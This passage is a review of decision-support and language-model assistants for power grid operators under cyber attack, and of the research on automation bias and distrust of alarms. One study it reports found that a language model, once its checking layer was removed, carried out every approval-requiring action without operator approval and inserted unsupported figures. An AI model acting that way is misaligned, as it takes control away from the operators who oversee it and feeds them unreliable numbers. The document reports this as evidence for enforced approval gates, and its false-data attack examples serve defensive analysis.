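Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, go from detection to a recommended schedule for power stations. They argue that an error by the detector matters because of its effect on the grid, so the schedule should take account of it. Their program sets a penalty for each missed attack and each false alarm, then adds up the penalties for each generator:

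Mᵢ = C_FN × (missed attacks) + C_FP × (false alarms)

It then raises the generator's cost in proportion to its share of all the penalties:

new cost = Cᵢ + α × Mᵢ / ΣM

Cᵢ is the ordinary cost of power from generator i, ΣM is the sum of M over all generators, and α sets the size of the extra charge. Suppose generator A costs $30 per megawatt-hour and generator B costs $35. The detector has missed three attacks and raised ten false alarms at A, and has missed one attack at B. If a missed attack counts 10 and a false alarm counts 1, M is 40 for A and 10 for B. With α at $10, A's cost rises by $8 to $38 and B's by $2 to $37, so the schedule now uses B first.

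The program also retrains the detector 100 times, each time giving more weight to the inputs that mattered most in the previous round, and keeps the cheapest schedule. The largest saving was 0.2% on the Oak Ridge disturbance recordings and 0.07% on Sherlock. On Sherlock, there was no saving when α was 1,000 or more.

These small savings don't show that the charges help, because both schedules included charges and differed only in whether the detector had been retrained. The total costs also include the charges, so a lower total needn't mean cheaper power. Because the formula divides by ΣM, a detector with a hundred times as many errors in the same proportions would produce the same charges.

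The biggest obstacle to using the method live is that the program needs as input which alarms were false and which attacks the detector missed. Labels provide this in a test, but nobody in a control room knows it until after an investigation, so the method could at best use old incidents to plan future schedules.

### Assistants that recommend grid actions

*Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) recommends actions during an attack meant to destabilize the grid. An alarm starts a model that examines the state of the grid and labels each load, a block of demand the operator can disconnect, by whether disconnecting it would steady the grid or make it less stable. Labeling the harmful choices is valuable because a hurried operator might otherwise pick one. The list can go to a person or to another program that makes the decision.

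Most recommenders deal with ordinary overloads. For example, the Austrian company enliteAI built a program that won a 2022 competition organised by RTE, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to give operators suggestions. When a line is overloaded, the program simulates two remedies. One is changing the connections inside substations, which sends power along different routes. The other is redispatch, which means changing how much each power station produces and is expensive. The program recommends whichever takes more load off the most heavily loaded line, or combines the two if neither is enough.

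The part of the software that chooses connections was trained by trial and error in a simulator, using a modified version of AlphaZero, a program known for learning chess and Go. The operator can set how strongly the software favors new connections over redispatch. The researchers tested several settings on 246 simulated days with overloads. Redispatch alone left 0.68% of the overload in place. An even balance between the two methods left 0.39% and needed about a fifth as much redispatch.

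The researchers switched off the simulator's attacks for that test, but they did check how plans perform when the forecast is wrong. They made switching plans for one forecast and applied them to days when wind power was 10% higher or lower than forecast, or 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced the overload, but a few produced overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. An attacker who can choose which numbers to falsify could try to cause such overloads.

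### Language-model assistants

Several recent designs use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to explain or choose among the results of other software. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), the model itself detects attacks by labeling traffic in Modbus, an industrial protocol, as normal or critical. A second prompt is for a short explanation that copies the most important items from the traffic and, if possible, names a small change that would have reversed the label. Because the explanation comes from a separate step, it may not reflect how the model chose the label.

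*Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) uses an optimisation program, rather than a language model, to choose which phasor measurement units to restore first after a disaster. The language model explains the choice and answers the operator's questions, such as whether there are now enough measurements to calculate the state of the whole grid. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) gives the model a larger role, training it to propose actions in a fixed format so that ordinary grid software can check them before anyone carries them out.

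Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a model of the Greek transmission grid and tightly restricted what its language model can do. The operator types a question, and the language model picks one of nine approved tools and fills in details such as the date. A separate program checks the request, runs the tool and returns the results as numbered facts. The language model may refer to a fact only by its number. The program then inserts the value, unit and time, and withholds any answer in which the language model has typed a figure itself.

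Three of the nine tools run only after the operator approves them. These three simulate the loss of a line or start a forecast. None of the nine can operate a breaker. Mylonas and colleagues compared their design with seven earlier ones, including GridMind, which connects a language model to contingency analysis, and aLLarMa, which interprets alarms. None of the publications on those seven describes a mandatory approval step.

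In 590 test runs, the assistant completed 93.7% of its tasks and never broke the rules on approved tools, number of steps, operator approval or the source of figures. When the researchers removed the checking program in a separate comparison, the same language model carried out all 45 requests that needed approval without getting it, and only 39% of its answers were free of unsupported figures. A program acted as the operator in both tests. The team plans a study with people in a simulated control room.

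The assistant sometimes returned solar power when asked for wind power, and it sometimes simulated the wrong hour. These mistakes would be easy to miss because the figures were genuine and the answer named their source. The grid model is also too coarse for an operator to rely on it for the flow on a particular line, because it divides total demand equally among 20 loads.

The researchers also tested corrupted measurements, but only invalid values and implausibly large or small ones. A plausible false reading would satisfy every rule. The assistant would choose the right tool and copy the false number with the correct unit and time.

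The table shows what kind of support each design gives and the situation it was built for.

| Design | Degree of support | Built for |
|---|---|---|
| PNNL's alert tool | Interpreting | Attacks |
| CyResGrid | Interpreting | Attacks |
| Language model that labels Modbus traffic | Interpreting | Attacks |
| CYPRES and CyPSA-Live | Interpreting, recommending and some acting | Attacks |
| Generator charges for detection errors | Recommending | Attacks |
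| Load-shedding model | Recommending | Attacks |
| enliteAI's agent | Recommending | Ordinary operation |
| Language model trained to propose actions | Recommending | Ordinary operation |
| Assistant for the Greek grid | Showing and interpreting | Ordinary operation |
| Restoration planner with explanations | Recommending | Recovery from disasters |

Decision-support designs for responding to attacks mostly cover computers and networks, while those for ordinary operation mostly cover power flows. A company could buy one of each and still leave the operator to connect them. If the two systems don't exchange data, the assistant for ordinary operation may base its advice on a reading that the attack detector has just flagged as false.

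### Advice from false readings

The line with two meters shows what can go wrong. Suppose its limit is 120 MW and its flow is again estimated as the average of the two readings. An assistant recommends a change whenever the estimate is above the limit, and each megawatt of generation the operator moves from one power station to another takes 0.4 MW off the line.

| Real flow | Meter readings | Estimate | Assistant's advice | What the line needs |
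|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 130 and 130 | 130 MW | Take 10 MW off the line | Nothing |
| 130 MW | 100 and 100 | 100 MW | None | 10 MW less |
| 100 MW | 100 and 130 | 115 MW | None | Nothing |
| 130 MW | 100 and 130 | 115 MW | None | 10 MW less |

In the first row, the operator moves 25 MW of generation unnecessarily (10 / 0.4 = 25). In the second row, the line carries 8% more than its limit, but nothing on the screen prompts the operator to check it. *Time Stepped Cyber Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (2026) found both effects in simulations of the 14-bus system, where false data hid real violations of operating limits and showed violations that did not exist.

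In the last two rows, the attacker has changed only one meter, and the residual test raises an alarm. The readings are the same in both rows, but only the fourth requires action. The average of 115 MW is below the limit, so an assistant that ignores the alarm recommends nothing in either row, which is a mistake in the fourth.

Simulating the advice first can catch an action that doesn't suit the estimated state of the grid, but it can't show that the estimate is wrong, because the simulation starts from the same estimate. In the first row, it would start at 130 MW and correctly calculate that moving 25 MW of generation lowers the flow to 120 MW, while the real flow would fall from 100 to 90 MW.

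The readings after the change may reveal the attack. If the attacker is holding both readings at 130 MW, the readings won't move when the operator shifts the generation, and the operator has good reason to distrust them. A more careful attacker could add 30 MW to whatever the meters measure. The screen would then show the flow falling from 130 to 120 MW, as the assistant predicted, and the operator would become more confident in the false readings.

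Once something has raised suspicion, the software could calculate its advice twice, with and without the suspect readings. Suppose 250 MW flows into the substation and its other lines carry 150 MW away, which leaves 100 MW for this line. The advice is to move 25 MW of generation if the two meters' readings are included, and to do nothing if they are left out. It depends entirely on readings that may be false, so the operator should check them before acting. If both calculations recommended the same action, the operator would not need to wait. The second calculation takes little computing time, but it does not help against an attack that nobody suspects.

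### Choosing a response

An operator who doubts the readings has several options besides following the advice or ignoring it. The table shows how each would work in the two cases where both meters are false.

| Response | Real flow 100 MW, screen shows 130 | Real flow 130 MW, screen shows 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify by telephone or crew | Prevents the needless change | Reveals the overload |
| Exclude both readings | Estimate returns to 100 MW if the other data are honest | Estimate rises to 130 MW if the other data are honest |
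| Run more cautiously, with a limit of 90 MW | Makes the needless change four times as large | Brings the real flow down to 120 MW |
| Isolate the substation's connection | Stops the false readings but leaves no remote ones | The same, and the overload remains |
| Go to manual control | A crew can read the meter and finds no overload | A crew can read the meter and report the overload |

Verification is usually the best place to start because it works in both cases and changes nothing on the grid. By the cost rule for acting on alarms, a phone call is worth making even when an attack is quite unlikely. If the operator has 15 minutes to relieve an overload, that is enough time to call but often not enough for a crew to drive to the site. While waiting, the operator can prepare to shift generation. If nobody answers in time, shifting 25 MW needlessly is probably a smaller mistake than losing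 the line, and it is easy to undo.

Even a check can carry risks. In GridEx III, it was unclear whether sending anyone to a substation was safe. A remote check can expose more equipment to the attacker. On a test bench that simulates an industrial process, *Safety Graph* (2026) found that connecting an engineer's workstation to the network to examine a controller made the workstation visible to the attacker, who could then attack it too. The remedy was to keep the workstation isolated during the diagnosis. Likewise, staff should read a suspect meter on site if they can, without plugging a laptop into the same network.

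Excluding data is fast, but the operator has to exclude the right data. If the meters read 100 and 130 MW and the operator drops the genuine reading, the estimate becomes wholly false. Dropping both avoids that choice, but this works only if the remaining measurements are genuine and there are enough of them to calculate the flow.

Running more cautiously means leaving a larger margin below the usual limits. It suits an operator who fears a hidden overload but can't find it. With a limit of 90 MW instead of 120 MW, a displayed flow of 100 MW leads to a 10 MW reduction, which is just enough if the attacker is hiding 30 MW but too little if the attacker is hiding 50 MW. If the displayed overload is imaginary, the lower limit makes things worse, because the assistant recommends taking 40 MW off the line, which means moving 100 MW of generation.

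Of these responses, only isolating a connection can shut the attacker out, but the operator loses the remote view and control that relied on it. If there is a real overload, someone has to relieve it from elsewhere on the grid. The operator may also lack the authority to cut the connection. FERC and NERC's *CYPRES Report* (2020), a study of companies' response plans by American regulators that is unrelated to the Texas prototype, mentions that a plan should settle who has authority to disconnect equipment. An assistant that recommends isolation could name the person who can approve it.

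Manual control is the slowest option and takes the most people, and it may have to go on for months, as it did in Ukraine. With SCADA offline, most of the software described here has no current data. The dispatcher still needs to know where each crew is, which procedure applies and whom to call, and PNNL's drawings included much of this information.

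## Automation bias, or relying on the system when it is wrong

Detectors and assistants make mistakes, and their designers usually count on the operator to catch them. Experiments since the 1990s show that people often follow an aid's wrong advice, or miss problems it doesn't flag, even when a correct reading is on the same screen. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, pilots and other people outside the power industry. The best-documented case in a grid control room involved no attacker. In August 2003, operators in Ohio took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well, but their alarm software had stopped working.

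### Bias, complacency and sensible reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume nothing is wrong because it gives no warning, despite contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on experiments from the 1990s, distinguishes two resulting errors. A commission error is following an aid's instruction without checking it against other sources, or despite other sources that contradict it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't detect it.

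In the earlier example of a line with two meters and a 120 MW limit, suppose another screen shows a neighbouring company's reading of the same line. If an attacker makes both meters read 130 MW when the real flow is 100 MW, an operator who moves generation as the assistant recommends, without looking at the neighbour's reading, makes a commission error. If the meters read 100 MW when the real flow is 130 MW, an operator who never looks at the neighbour's reading because no alarm has sounded makes an omission error. Without the neighbour's reading or any other source, the operator would probably do the same things, but the deception alone would be the cause. Training can't do much about that, whereas adding a second source could.

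Complacency is a closely related problem of attention. A complacent operator checks the aid too seldom, usually because it has worked well for a long time, and this does no harm until the aid makes a mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and proposed a single explanation based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, which is how dispatchers work for most of a shift.

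Loss of skill is a separate problem. An operator who has lost the skill may see that the two readings disagree but be unable to work out which is right.

Relying on a good aid is often sensible, too. In the earlier example of a detector that judges the grid every minute, the chance of an attack in a minute without an alarm was about 1 in 2.7 million. An operator who doesn't phone a substation at those odds isn't biased, even if an attack turns out to be under way. Judging whether an operator showed automation bias requires knowing not only the outcome but also what evidence the operator had or could reasonably have got.

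### The founding experiments

Linda Skitka ran the founding experiments on automation bias with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In one of them, 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

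The table shows the average number of events the students handled correctly. Skitka doesn't report the last figure in the third row, but it follows from the totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid didn't announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

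Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nine of the 39 students in the analysis followed all six.

The aid was still worth having, because it improved the overall score. It raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by roughly 50 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same and all mistakes were equally serious, the aid would do more harm than good once it was wrong about more than one event in five. Such an average is a poor guide during an attack, because the attacker chooses where the aid will be wrong. A detector can be right almost all the time in normal operation and still miss nearly all false values that are consistent with one another.

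The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, and they put the figure at about 81%. Telling operators how reliable a detector is may therefore not stop them from over-relying on it. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

The students who followed wrong instructions may have disbelieved the gauges or never looked at them. Skitka investigated this with written scenarios that gave both sources equal prominence. In one, 61 students imagined being the shift supervisor at a nuclear power plant. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor core was overheating, and the students knew how reliable each source was. Overall, they showed no preference for the computer. Scenarios set in an aircraft and a car gave the same result, so Skitka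 concluded that people in the flight experiments had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

Students in the reactor scenario also preferred acting to doing nothing. The average scores imply that they chose to shut down the reactor in about 68% of cases, whether it was the computer or the gauges that indicated a shutdown. The preference was stronger when failing to act could have released radioactivity. If operators share this tendency, an attacker who fakes an overload has an advantage over one who hides a real overload, because operators would respond to the fake one by acting.

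The participants were students earning course credit, so nothing serious depended on their answers. But their task was easier than an operator's would be under attack, because they knew which instruments were always right.

### Professionals and recent work

Experience reduces over-reliance on automation but does not eliminate it. In a simulator experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, every pilot who received a false warning to shut down an engine shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only have reduced the engine to idle. In another study they reviewed, pilots with about 440 hours of flying noticed more of an aid's failures than non-pilots did, but both groups were complacent. When a device that warned experienced air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft failed near the end of a simulation, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they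 worked without the device.

Doctors are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

Much of the newest research uses tasks that have little in common with running a grid. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, used a simulated drone that had to avoid collisions. They distinguish compliance, which is responding when the aid raises an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. Earlier work found that false alarms and misses affect the two differently. A study of grid operators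 would have to measure both, because the detectors described earlier differ greatly in which of these errors they make more often.

Almost nobody has measured automation bias in grid operators under cyber attack. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory planned to time how quickly utility staff recognised a simulated attack, but its tool was still a set of drawings. The tests of the assistant for the Greek grid used a program in place of a human operator. It's reasonable to expect automation bias in control rooms, because it has been found in several professions with similar work, but nobody knows whether operators would follow 10% or 65% of a detector's wrong advice. Dispatchers already doubt their screens more than most people do, and their habit of checking that power in equals power out may protect them somewhat.

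### August 2003

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software froze while processing an event. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the company had no alarm to warn that the software had failed. The rest of the system generally kept collecting correct data, so the operators could have found each line outage by searching their displays. But that would have meant repeatedly scanning many screens by hand, and they saw no reason to do it while the alarms were quiet.

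One of the servers running the alarm software failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. Both failures sent automatic pages to the company's IT staff, who didn't tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen, and they didn't ask the operators to confirm that they were working. Telling the operators would have helped, but it couldn't have prevented the whole delay because, according to NERC, the IT staff had no way to know about the alarms for at least the first 40 minutes.

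The operators had clues that their alarms had failed. At 14:32, the neighbouring company American Electric Power phoned to say that a high-voltage line between the two systems had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm for this, and its operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. More calls followed from a nuclear plant, FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre and the two organisations that coordinated the region's grids. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds took up to 59. Chart recorders in the control room drew flat lines because they were repeating the last valid value, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed. An operator finally told the IT staff about the alarms at 15:42, slightly earlier than NERC's figure of more than 90 minutes implies.

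It was probably reasonable to doubt the first call, but not the whole series. Suppose the chance of dead alarms on a given afternoon is one in 1,000, and a caller is 20 times as likely to report an outage missing from the alarm list if the alarms are dead as if they are working. The first such call raises the probability of dead alarms to only 2%. A second independent call raises it to 29% and a third to 89%. Operators who judge each call separately never get past 2%. They discard each call because the screen is quiet, even though the calls are evidence that the alarms have failed.

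Automation bias was only one cause of the blackout. The Task Force also blamed overgrown trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, and the control room lacked a wall display that would have shown which lines were out. The investigators found no evidence that malicious actors or the computer worms then circulating had played any part. But an intruder who stopped only the alarm software could create the same conditions on purpose. An attack detector can also fail this way. If its data feed stops and the display stays green, the operator sees the same thing as on a day without an attack.

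Twenty years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had asked in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) who would notice when an alarm system wasn't working properly. She doubted that the operator would, because people stop monitoring automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A company could check its detector by sending a harmless test event through the whole chain every five minutes and displaying the time the last one arrived. A test like that at FirstEnergy would have exposed the frozen alarms by about 14:20. A separate computer should do the checking, because an intruder who controls the detector could also forge the test result.

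### Keeping a human in the loop

A common response to the risk of wrong advice is to have software recommend an action and a person approve it, so that the person can catch the software's mistakes. Both the French and the Greek assistant leave the final decision to the operator. To catch mistakes, the operator needs independent evidence, enough time, the skill to use both, and the authority to overrule the software. An attacker who controls part of the display can undermine all four.

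Independent evidence is the hardest to get. Bainbridge points out that companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person, using more data and more precise criteria, so the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. An operator who has only the detector's data will seldom do better than the detector. The operator's advantage is information the software lacks, such as a call from a crew or the knowledge that a colleague is switching a line.

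If an attacker has falsified the SCADA data, the trend chart, the state estimate, the contingency analysis and the assistant's advice will all agree, because they all rely on the same false data. An operator can easily mistake them for four independent sources, but approval based only on them is not an independent check. Operators may also discount independent evidence, as FirstEnergy's did when several callers provided it.

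Time can be short even when the operator has the full 15 minutes to relieve an overload. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been monitoring an automatic system and suddenly has to take over hasn't had that preparation, and can act only on minimal information. An attacker can also reduce the time available by hiding the overload. If false readings hide it for ten minutes, the operator loses those ten minutes before seeing any sign of it. At FirstEnergy, nearly an hour and a half passed between the last valid alarm and the call to IT, and the operators couldn't use that time because they didn't know anything was wrong.

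Skill fades when people don't use it. Bainbridge observes that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Diagnosis suffers as well as manual control, because people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn it properly only by acting on it and seeing the result. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. After the 2015 cyber attack in Ukraine, the power companies recovered quickly because their staff still knew how to operate by hand. The ability to work out which of several plausible readings is false is even rarer, and few dispatchers ever get to practise it on a real attack.

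Operators may have the authority to act but be unable to use it. The Ukrainian operators were entitled to close their breakers, but the intruders controlled the computers. Operators may also reasonably decline to use their authority. FirstEnergy's staff discussed a full restart of the system to restore the alarms but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have left them with even fewer working tools for an unknown time. Overruling an attack detector can involve a similar choice. Rejecting suspect data may leave the operator with too little data to run the grid.

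Suppose each of the four conditions holds in 80% of attacks, independently of the others. All four then hold in only 41% of attacks (0.8⁴), before accounting for automation bias. An attacker needs to defeat only one condition and will look for the weakest.

Adding a person to an AI system may not improve its decisions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of work on people and AI, reports that the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement tasks. Those results can't be applied directly to a cyber attack, where the AI may be working from false data and the operator may be able to check it by telephone. The argument for keeping a human in the loop is strongest in that case. Requiring the operator to get one reading from outside SCADA before approving a major change is a real safeguard, but requiring only a click on "approve" may not be.

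### Warnings, instructions and a second person

The obvious remedies did poorly in another of Skitka's experiments, in which 144 students flew the simulated flights alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. They taught a third group about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

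On average, the students followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. According to Skitka, a second person, the order to check and the word on the screen made no significant difference. Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

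This suggests that a company can't solve the problem by putting a second dispatcher in front of the same displays or adding a line to the procedures. But the co-pilots in the experiment were also busy with multiplication problems, so a colleague whose only job is to check might do better. That person should probably use a different source, such as the neighbouring company's readings. The scenario experiments support this, because students used contrary evidence sensibly when it was right in front of them. The neighbour's reading should appear next to the assistant's advice, labelled with its source.

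### Showing uncertainty

Displaying an aid's confidence has helped professionals in at least one experiment. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a simulator study of 30 instructor pilots using an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Some saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment, while others knew only its overall reliability. The first group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

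A detector can display only the uncertainty it can calculate, so false readings that look normal in every way can lead it to report "no attack" with high confidence. An operator who sees "98% confident" may be less likely to check than one who sees only a green light. The display would be safer if it also stated what the detector can't assess, for instance: "No unusual traffic. This detector can't recognise false readings that agree with each other."

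### Explanations

An explanation should let the operator see why the software is wrong, and sometimes it does. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, automation that takes over more work helps more when it is right and causes more trouble when it fails. Its proposed way to keep the benefit and reduce the harm is transparency, because a person who can see what the automation is doing stays more aware of the situation.

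In other experiments, explanations increased overreliance. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their final decisions. An explanation can make advice look well founded to someone who doesn't check it.

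*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its experiments, people weighed the effort of checking against what they stood to gain. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than working it out from scratch, and otherwise did little.

By that standard, many explanations from attack detectors are not very useful. An operator who sees "packet count, 0.50" in a SHAP list can't easily check whether that is a good reason for an alarm. The assistant can also accurately explain a recommendation that is based on false data. If both meters falsely read 130 MW, it can truthfully say that it recommends moving generation because both show the line over its limit. The second meter makes the explanation more convincing, even though the attacker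 controls both.

A more useful explanation would show the operator what to check: "This advice depends on two meters at one substation, and both send their readings over the same link. Phone the crew there to confirm." Tong proposes that alerts should also include the software's known weaknesses, such as oversensitivity to noise in this type of data. Neither idea has been shown to help operators during an attack.

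### Asking for the operator's judgement first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before they used an AI's advice. In one design, people had to give their own answer before they could see the AI's and simply adopt it. The others made them ask for the advice or wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less and gave the lowest ratings to the most effective ones.

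The operator could enter an expected flow for the line before the assistant shows its recommendation. An operator who expects 100 MW, because demand has hardly changed since the last check, will be surprised by a reading of 130 MW and may phone to check it. Making the estimate also keeps diagnostic skills in use, which is important because, as Bainbridge notes, people who follow advice get no practice at diagnosing problems themselves. Estimating first does little against an attacker who changes the readings slowly, because the operator's expectation will drift along with them.

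Writing down a forecast takes time and effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. With 72 alarms a day, nobody could write down a forecast before each one. It makes more sense to ask for a forecast only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as disconnecting customers, and to skip it when a line has to be taken out of service immediately.

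### Practice with failing aids

People check an aid more carefully after they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of its failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. This training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Of the remedies discussed here, exposing operators to failures during training has the evidence closest to control-room work, but that evidence comes from one small experiment on equipment faults, with no attacker trying to mislead anyone.

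Failures staged to keep operators alert should happen in a simulator. Bainbridge warns against making a working system fail more often for this purpose, because the operator will stop trusting it. She also notes that a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies rather than a fixed response to each event.

For operators, the exercises would have to include every way the aid can be wrong. In one session, the assistant could recommend relieving an overload that exists only on the screen. In another, the detector could raise no alarm while a neighbouring company phones to report a line outage. A third could start with a detector that has stopped receiving data. The trainer should also run sessions in which the aid is right, or the operators will learn only to ignore it.

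## Distrust, or rejecting the system when it is right

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a detector or assistant that would have helped them, most often because false alarms have taught them to. Ignoring a poor alarm can be sensible, and it is hard to distinguish this from ignoring a useful one. Cyber attacks can also lead operators to doubt sound instruments, because they know that others may be giving false readings. The experiments on this are small, and most involve pilots, air traffic controllers or nuclear operators rather than grid operators.

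### What it means to trust a machine

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the help fails. Reliance is what the person then does, which may not match their trust. An operator may trust an assistant but have no time to open it, or distrust a detector and still phone the substation because a call takes almost no effort.

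Disuse means rejecting automation that could have helped, as some paper-mill operators did when their companies brought in automated controllers. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. This requires operators to judge each of the automation's functions separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, when the header-based detector that Hoque and colleagues tested raises no alarm, an operator should be reassured about blocked reports but hardly at all about changed values. Lee and See also say trust should change as the automation's performance changes, for instance by dropping while crews are switching lines and the detector makes more mistakes.

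Hoff and Bashir's review *Trust in automation* (2015) covers 127 studies and divides trust into three parts. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang et al. link it to culture, age and gender, among other things. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as workload and perceived risk, which Pearson et al. (2016) studied. Learned trust comes from experience, including experience with the system being used.

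A company can't do much about its operators' dispositions, and hiring suspicious people might not help. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency scale noticed 53% of an automated system's failures, while those who scored low noticed 19%. Learned trust is easier to raise or lower, because operators learn from every false alarm.

### How false alarms lower response

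People who get many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students responded to alarms at about the rate that the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. Only about 10% responded to every alarm when most were true, or to none when most were false.

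Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true lowers accuracy. If 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments with 256 people, who did a quality-control task with an alarm alongside one or two other tasks. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When half or fewer were true and there was no way to check them, most people left many alarms unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could check an alarm against the raw data, even if checking took more effort. Adding another task altered the result,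 so the benefit of being able to check alarms may be smaller in an emergency, when operators are busiest.

Even with the least reliable alarm in those experiments, one alarm in ten was real. With the detector in the earlier example, which has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, only one alarm in 150 is real. Nobody has measured how operators treat such a detector's alarms over months of work, but there is little reason to expect them to respond better than the students did.

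Energy professionals have overlooked correct alerts in training. *PowerRange* (Bader, Wagner and Serror, 2026) describes two one-day sessions on a simulated grid, with 11 and 15 participants. In both sessions, an intrusion detector detected the attackers scanning the network, but the team responsible for IT and OT overlooked its alerts. The researchers think this was probably because the detector had raised many false alarms during set-up, which people had to classify by hand. Unfamiliarity and stress may also have contributed, since participants largely left unfamiliar tools unused and, later in the attack, were so stressed that they struggled to use the detector at all. The sessions did not measure the effect of the false alarms, because they had no comparison group with a detector that raised fewer.

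Explaining false alarms may limit the distrust they cause. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing on public warnings, reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened are usually no less responsive to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are harder to excuse, though information afterwards can make people more willing to accept them. For an operator, the explanation could be as short as "Maintenance on line 3 caused this morning's alarms. It ends at 16:00." The operator then has a reason to take an alarm at 17:00 seriously.

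### Sensible doubt and disuse

When an alarm is right one time in 150, an operator who declines to disconnect the control network is judging it correctly, because by the earlier cost rule such an alarm justifies only a phone call. Failing to make that call would be disuse of the system.

Probability matching would be disastrous with such an alarm. An operator who answered one alarm in 150 would make a call about every three and a half months and ignore 149 of every 150 real alarms. The reasoning that these alarms are nearly always false feels sound, but it leaves out how little effort a call takes.

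To judge whether ignoring an alarm was a mistake, an investigator has to know what response the operator skipped and what else needed doing at the time. If there were dozens of false alarms a day, an operator could reasonably leave some alarms unanswered. The fault would then lie with the detector or whoever set its threshold, and telling operators to trust it more would be bad advice.

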